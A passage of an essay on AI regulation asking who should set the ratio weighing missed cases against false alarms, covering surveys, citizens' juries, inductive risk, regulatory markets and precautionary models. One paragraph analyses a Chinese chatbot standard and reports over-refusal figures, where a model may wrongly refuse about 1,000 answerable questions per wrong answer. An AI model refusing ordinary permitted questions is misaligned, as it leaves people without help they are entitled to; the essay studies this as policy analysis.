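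Few studies have tested the method with people. The early papers mostly used simulated respondents whose weights the researchers already knew. In 2022, Safinah Ali and colleagues presented the first working version for people, a web page, along with an exploratory user study and advice for later studies. The method looks useful for helping a regulator's own experts work out what they think. It isn't ready to be used to set a number in a law, and it shares the main weakness of the surveys, since it measures whatever opinion people have when they are asked.

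### Deliberative panels

A deliberative panel gives people time to form an opinion. The organisers choose a small, varied group, often by lottery, whose members hear from experts, ask questions and debate before making recommendations. In Australia, Stacy Carter and colleagues ran a citizens' jury in 2023 on when, if ever, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Thirty adults, chosen to reflect the population, worked online for fifteen days and met in Sydney for three.

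The jurors recommended an independently governed charter for AI in health care. Their other recommendations included ones on the balance of benefits and harms, fairness, patients' rights and technical standards. This advice is useful for governing the software, but a regulator can't derive R from it, because nobody had asked the jurors how many false alarms should count as much as one missed disease.

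Panels can bring up reasons that a survey leaves out. In 2017, two juries of Sydney women aged 70 to 74 considered whether the national breast-screening programme should stop inviting women of their age. Majorities in both wanted the invitations to continue, partly because an invitation showed that society still cared about older women. Dennison and colleagues mention this kind of recognition as a benefit of screening, but it wasn't among the five things their survey respondents could trade. An R calculated from that survey therefore omits it, though it may partly explain why so many people chose screening with no medical benefit.

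Thirty people are too few to measure what a population thinks, and whoever writes the briefing material can influence the result, as the extra slides did in the bowel survey. A confident juror may sway the others. Opposing groups could help write the briefing, and the organisers could publish it. They could also run two separate juries to see whether they agree. A jury costs far more per person than an online survey, though the cost is small compared with that of a clinical trial.

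The two methods would work better together. For a melanoma detector, a survey could measure how far patients, dermatologists and people who have had a needless biopsy disagree about R. A panel that included all three groups could then compare the missed cancers, biopsies and delays for people with other skin diseases that would result per 1,000 patients at R = 20, R = 80 and R = 230. It could say which values it would accept and, if it couldn't agree on one, report a range and the reasons for the disagreement. A regulator could then check whether the software beats the alternatives throughout that range, as ADNEX did for ovarian tumours.

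## Which body should have the last word?

A survey or a panel can advise on the cost ratio, R, but someone still has to adopt a number. Experts could be given that job, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can be neutral and report only what the evidence shows. They call the difficulty inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

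### Can experts avoid the choice?

Many philosophers wanted to keep values out of the part of science that tests theories. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes this as an attempt to hold science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If, for example, selling a bad batch of buckles is as bad as throwing away 4 good ones, the factory should sell a batch only if the risk of a defect is below 20%. If selling a bad batch of the drug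 is as bad as throwing away 9,999 good ones, the risk must be below 0.01%.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) explains that he wanted them to report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a doctor may be about to give to a child and a vet to a monkey. If the risk is one in 1,000, a vet with an R of 100 should use the vaccine and a doctor with an R of 100,000 should not. A scientist who declared the vaccine "safe" or "unsafe" would make the wrong decision for one of them.

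A well-calibrated classifier does roughly what Jeffrey asked of scientists. The provider's model estimates a 3% risk that a lesion is cancer, and each hospital compares that estimate with its own threshold. Rudner had already objected to this kind of proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. That is true, but an error in the estimate often doesn't change the decision. A hospital with a 10% threshold will make the same decision if the real risk is anywhere between 2% and 4%.

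Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, arguing that scientists also take inductive risks when they choose methods and interpret data. In one of her examples, from research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone who mainly fears missing a cause of cancer has a reason to count the doubtful slides as tumours. That decision then affects every probability calculated from the labelled slides.

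Training labels raise the same problem for a classifier. Suppose that, in a group of lesions the software can't distinguish, 5% are clear melanomas and another 5% are borderline. If pathologists label the borderline ones as melanoma, a calibrated model will estimate a 10% risk for the whole group. If they label them benign, it will estimate 5%. A hospital with R = 12 has a threshold of 7.7%, so the pathologists' labels would determine whether it refers all these patients (at 10%) or none (at 5%), even though the hospital chose R.

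In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) makes a similar argument about programs that predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. Designing them involves trade-offs that reflect values and can affect some groups more than others. For example, developers can't observe every crime, so they often train these programs on arrests. If the police patrol one district more heavily, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will rate those residents as more dangerous. A judge can't correct this by choosing a different threshold for everyone.

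Karaca goes further, arguing that developers have to make social value judgements because they must set the error costs used in training. This seems too strong, since a developer can train a model without weighting the errors and let someone else choose R later. But leaving the weights out isn't always neutral. If a simple model can use only one of two blood tests, the weight may determine which one it uses, as in the earlier example. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, adds that values from outside science also affect how much it matters when nobody can follow a model's workings.

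Choosing how to report a result can also involve value judgements. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid making them. The developers of the Durham police's HART tool, for instance, had to decide what counted as "high" risk before any officer saw a result.

How much this matters will vary from system to system. The philosopher Wendy Parker objected that a similar argument about climate models exaggerated the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. With a classifier, the provider can often check how much difference such judgements make. It could train the model twice, once with the borderline lesions labelled as cancer and once with them labelled benign, and publish how many patients would get a different decision. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists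 to be precise about their value judgements, and this would be an easy way to do it. Experts can then leave the choice of R to someone else, as Jeffrey wanted, as long as they disclose the judgements they couldn't hand over.

### Comparing the candidates

Whoever sets R needs to know how the errors affect people and should be accountable to those people. It also helps if they don't profit from one kind of error and can change R when circumstances change. The table compares six candidates on these points.

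| Body | Information | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Ability to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Broad, with little technical detail | To voters | Lobbying and donations | Slow |
| Regulator | Can demand test results | To ministers, legislators and courts | Fear of blame | Moderate |
| Standards body | Strong on methods | Mainly to its members | Many members work for providers | Slow |
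| Provider | Best on the system | To customers and shareholders | Profits from sales | Fast |
| Deployer | Best on local cases | Varies | Its own budget | Fast |
| Court | What the parties present | Public reasons and appeals | Usually little | Only when someone sues |

Providers and deployers have the best information but also the most to gain from setting R to suit themselves. A provider that faces lawsuits over missed cases, but not over false alarms, has a reason to set R too high, while a hospital with too few dermatologists has a reason to set it too low.

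A legislature has the best claim to decide whose losses count. The usual objection to putting numbers in statutes is that technology changes faster than legislators can amend the law. That is a good objection to a fixed sensitivity, which implies a different R for every new model, but a weaker one to a fixed R, because R depends on the harm the errors do. A better melanoma detector doesn't change how bad it is to miss a melanoma, though a better treatment for late-stage melanoma would.

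Regulators can look at evidence that companies keep from the public, and can hire people who understand it. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies can use machine learning in their own decisions without breaking the constitutional limits on delegating power, because officials still specify what the algorithm should aim for. They also expected that officials would have to put numbers on value judgements they had previously made in words. Their argument holds only if officials make those judgements themselves. If an agency buys a fraud detector and leaves the threshold at 50%, it has let whoever wrote the software set R = 1.

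An agency that uses a detector has the same conflict of interest as any other deployer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) writes that government auditors have counted over 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in the US federal government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, uses machine learning to look for insider trading. A false alarm there takes up some of the agency's staff time, but the harm to the person under investigation may be far greater. Karanicolas notes the lack of clear performance standards and warns that human review of automated decisions isn't always meaningful. The report recommends publishing risk assessments and suggests setting up bodies in which agencies and civil society groups make decisions together.

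Courts are probably the most independent of the six, but they see only the disputes brought to them. In State v. Loomis (2016), which Biddle discusses, a man objected to a judge's use of the COMPAS program in sentencing him because its developer kept the method secret. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores if they came with written warnings and didn't determine the sentence. It set no limit on how many people the program could wrongly rate as dangerous. Courts are better placed to judge whether another body had good reasons for its R than to choose one themselves.

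### The democratic deficit and licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems with how Western governments regulate AI. The "technical deficit" is that legislators can require a system to be fair or robust but struggle to turn those words into tests. Governments have therefore passed the work to standards bodies, which creates a "democratic deficit" because private organisations then make political choices.

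Private standards used to raise this problem less often. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats and killed people. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for them. Everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but there is no such agreement about how many false accusations are acceptable to catch one fraudster. The international standard on managing AI systems doesn't settle such questions, because it lets each business set its own objectives.

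China has used a technical standard to limit both missed cases and over-refusals. Under the 2024 standard, which Hadfield and Clark describe, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Western laws on general-purpose models have no such limits. If one question in 1,000 should be refused, a model that just meets both limits will wrongly refuse about 1,000 questions for each one it wrongly answers.

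But someone has to define what counts as an error before the limits can be applied. Chinese rules require these services to uphold "core socialist values", so a refusal to discuss a banned political subject may count as a success. As with the pathologists' labels, a government can publish precise error limits and still make the most important choice when it decides which questions should be refused.

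Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government audited their results and could revoke the licences of those that failed. Hadfield and Clark hope this would attract money and talent to the search for better ways to test AI.

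Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators would work for missed cases and false alarms only if the government set a target for both. One target they suggest is the frequency of illegal content online. If that were the only target for social networks, the cheapest private regulator might be one that made its clients delete anything doubtful, since wrongly deleted posts wouldn't count against it. A second target for wrongful deletions would fix this, but the government would then have to decide how to balance the two.

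The companies would also be paying the regulators they choose. Banks paid credit-rating agencies in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark want to keep the threat of losing a licence realistic, possibly by limiting each regulator's share of the market. That would help if the government could measure the outcomes itself. It would be much harder in their example of biological weapons, where an expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to misuse. The group would in effect be setting R, and it should have to publish its reasons. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a market would presumably regulate.)

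### Can an official price for a life supply the ratio?

American agencies already put a price on the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life, when they assess new rules. They base it largely on how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,320 a year for an additional one-in-10,000 risk of dying. On average, one of them will die from it each year, and together they receive $13.2 million, which was the Department of Transportation's figure for 2023. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and nobody uses it to decide what to spend on rescuing a particular person, such as a trapped miner.

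The same price can help weigh missed cases against false alarms. NHTSA expects its braking rule to save at least 362 lives a year, which are worth about $4.8 billion at this price. In the earlier example, one extra needless braking every 10,000 miles meant 300 million more false alarms a year. The lives saved would justify those false alarms only if each one cost less than about $16 on average, including any crashes it caused. At one false alarm every 100,000 miles, the limit would be about $160. Both limits leave out the injuries prevented and the cost of the equipment.

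An official price makes different rules consistent, so that a government doesn't spend ten times as much to prevent a death from cancer as a death on the road. But it supplies only part of R. If one missed melanoma in ten leads to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented, a missed case costs $1.32 million. R is then 330 if a false alarm costs $4,000 in money, time and worry, and 165 if it costs $8,000. In the DERM-003 trial, DERM and dermatologists broke even at an R of about 230, so the choice between them could depend on the price of a needless referral, which is at least as hard to agree on as the price of a death.

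The source of the number is also open to criticism. Workers in dangerous jobs are paid for the risk and may have some choice about it, unlike a pedestrian in front of a car with poor brakes. Governments disagree about the amount as well. Britain's official figure for a road death is several times lower than the American one, and using it would reduce R proportionally.

A deeper objection is that no single scale can measure some losses. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) discusses "protected values", which people refuse to trade for any amount of something else. People who hold them violate the continuity axiom of decision theory. For example, a person might prefer no hospital appointment to a needless one, and strongly prefer a needless one to dying of melanoma. Under the axiom, this person must be willing to accept some sufficiently small risk of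 death to avoid the appointment. If they won't accept any such risk, R is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the software has to flag everyone.

Hardly anyone could consistently refuse to trade lives for anything else. Biopsies and journeys to hospital also carry a tiny risk of death, so a person who refused would still have to compare the deaths on each side. And if a death and the jailing of an innocent person are both infinitely bad, no threshold is acceptable for a program that predicts violent crime.

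A more moderate objection is that people can compare missed cases and false alarms only roughly. The usual reply is that every threshold already puts them on one scale, because it implies a value of R. A hospital that uses a threshold does make this comparison, which is a good reason to disclose the value. But the value may still be wrong, and the hospital's doctors may not believe it.

The small-improvement argument in philosophy supports the idea of a rough comparison. Suppose a doctor can't say whether one missed melanoma is worse than 50 needless biopsies. If the two were exactly equally bad, 49 biopsies would be less bad than the missed melanoma. But the doctor would probably be just as unsure about 49. More thought might produce an exact number, but for now a range, say from 20 to 100, describes the doctor's view better. That range is still useful because it rules out R = 1 and R =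 10,000.

### The regulator's own two errors

A regulator that decides whether to allow a system can approve a harmful one or block a good one, and it gets far more blame for the first mistake. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received a presidential medal for keeping thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. When the agency delays a good product, the patients who would have benefited seldom find out. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want, although companies push the other way because they know exactly what a delay costs them.

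Supporters of each side have their own principle. The weak precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Under the weak innovation principle, regulators should take full account of how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible, because each draws attention to the harm from one kind of error a regulator can make. The stronger forms conflict, because each treats a different error as so bad that nothing could outweigh it.

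Kaivanto models the regulator as a detector. The regulator uses evidence about a system to give it an uncertain danger score, and blocks the system if the score is above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on R, the cost of approving a harmful system divided by the cost of blocking a harmless one. (Kaivanto uses the inverse ratio.) If R is high enough, the best cutoff is so low that almost any system would fail, so the regulator should block the system without waiting for more evidence. If R is low enough, the regulator should approve it at once. In between, the evidence can change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

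The width of the middle range depends on how well the evidence separates harmful systems from harmless ones. The table gives the range's limits, assuming that half of all systems are harmful and that the regulator ignores the evidence when it would make a difference for fewer than about 0.4% of the systems the regulator might misjudge. Kaivanto uses this tolerance as an illustration.

| Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | Block at once if R is above | Approve at once if R is below |
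|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 23 | 1/23 |
| 2 | about 1,500 | about 1/1,500 |

With good evidence, even a regulator that thinks a bad approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block should look at the results before deciding. If the evidence is worthless, or people don't trust it, there is no middle range. Anyone with an R slightly above 1 will then want a ban, and anyone with an R slightly below 1 will want approval. Kaivanto offers this as an explanation for polarised arguments about AI.

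Regulators can run a trial period through a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tests a product for a limited time under supervision. In 2024, 142 were active worldwide, mostly outside AI, and Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. Kaivanto argues that limiting a product's scale and duration keeps the cost ratio in the middle range.

Limiting a trial's scale doesn't lower R by itself. If a melanoma detector runs in 1% of hospitals, the harm from a bad detector and the benefit from a good one both fall to about 1% of what they would be nationally, so their ratio, R, stays the same. A trial lowers R if it also makes mistakes less harmful, for instance by having a dermatologist recheck every lesion, or if the regulator can end it more easily than it could withdraw a product that every hospital relies on. Delay can also do harm, since a good detector would have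 found cancers in the other 99% of hospitals. Kaivanto's basic model shows when evidence could change the decision, but the regulator still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the delay.

Kaivanto thinks this approach is unsuitable for general-purpose models because nobody can list all their uses, so the costs of misjudging them can't be estimated. He also accepts that opposing interest groups will contest the costs for any system. A regulator can use Kaivanto's model to work out what to do for a given R, but someone still has to supply R.

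### Dividing the decision

No single body does well on every point, so it makes sense to split the decision. The legislature could state whose losses count. A regulator could then set a range for R, and each deployer could choose a value within it and publish the choice.

The legislature's part may matter most. In the earlier bank loan example, R was 15 when only the bank's losses counted and 5 when a refused applicant's losses counted too. Legislators don't need to know any statistics to debate whether a bank should have to consider the applicant's losses, and voters can follow the debate.

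For a melanoma detector, the law might require the regulator to count the harm to people with cancer, people who get needless biopsies and others waiting for a dermatologist, but not the provider's profits. After commissioning a survey and a panel, the regulator might allow any R from 20 to 100, which means thresholds from about 4.8% down to 1%. A hospital could choose R = 30, a threshold of 3.2%, and publish that choice with its estimates of missed cancers and false alarms per 1,000 patients. The provider would have to supply calibrated probabilities and let hospitals change the threshold. If someone sued, a court could check whether the regulator had given good reasons for the range and whether the hospital had stayed within it.

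Under this arrangement, nobody has to pretend that one exact value is right, and Jeffrey's doctor and vet can reach different decisions. The regulator can change the range without a new statute. Publishing the choices would also let the regulator compare patient outcomes at hospitals with different thresholds.

The main drawback is unequal treatment. Two people with a 2% risk could go to different hospitals, and only one would get a referral. With a range from 20 to 100, this could happen to anyone with a risk between 1% and 4.8%. Narrowing the range to 40 to 60 would limit the problem to people with a risk between about 1.6% and 2.4%, but would leave hospitals less freedom to adapt.

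Hospitals short of money may also all choose the lowest R, because it produces the fewest referrals. The regulator should therefore set the lower limit as if every hospital would use it.

Bad calibration could make the published number misleading. If the true odds of cancer are twice what the model reports, a hospital that declares R = 30 is really using R = 15, which is outside the permitted range. Someone would have to check the model regularly against local results.

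Splitting the decision also makes it easier to avoid blame. After a missed cancer, the hospital can say it stayed within the range, and the regulator can say the hospital chose the threshold. Requiring each to publish reasons for its part of the decision would help, but only if journalists, patients' groups or courts read them.

R alone doesn't reveal which behaviour raises a score, though some deployers will object that publishing it helps people evade detection. Publishing details about how a fraud detector works may do so. Karanicolas's advice on enforcement seems right here, that agencies should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighs the public interest.

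Local choice makes less sense when the people at risk can't choose the deployer. A patient can sometimes pick another hospital, but a pedestrian can't pick which car approaches, and a child in an abusive image can't pick the messaging service that carries it. In those cases the regulator should set a single R for everyone.
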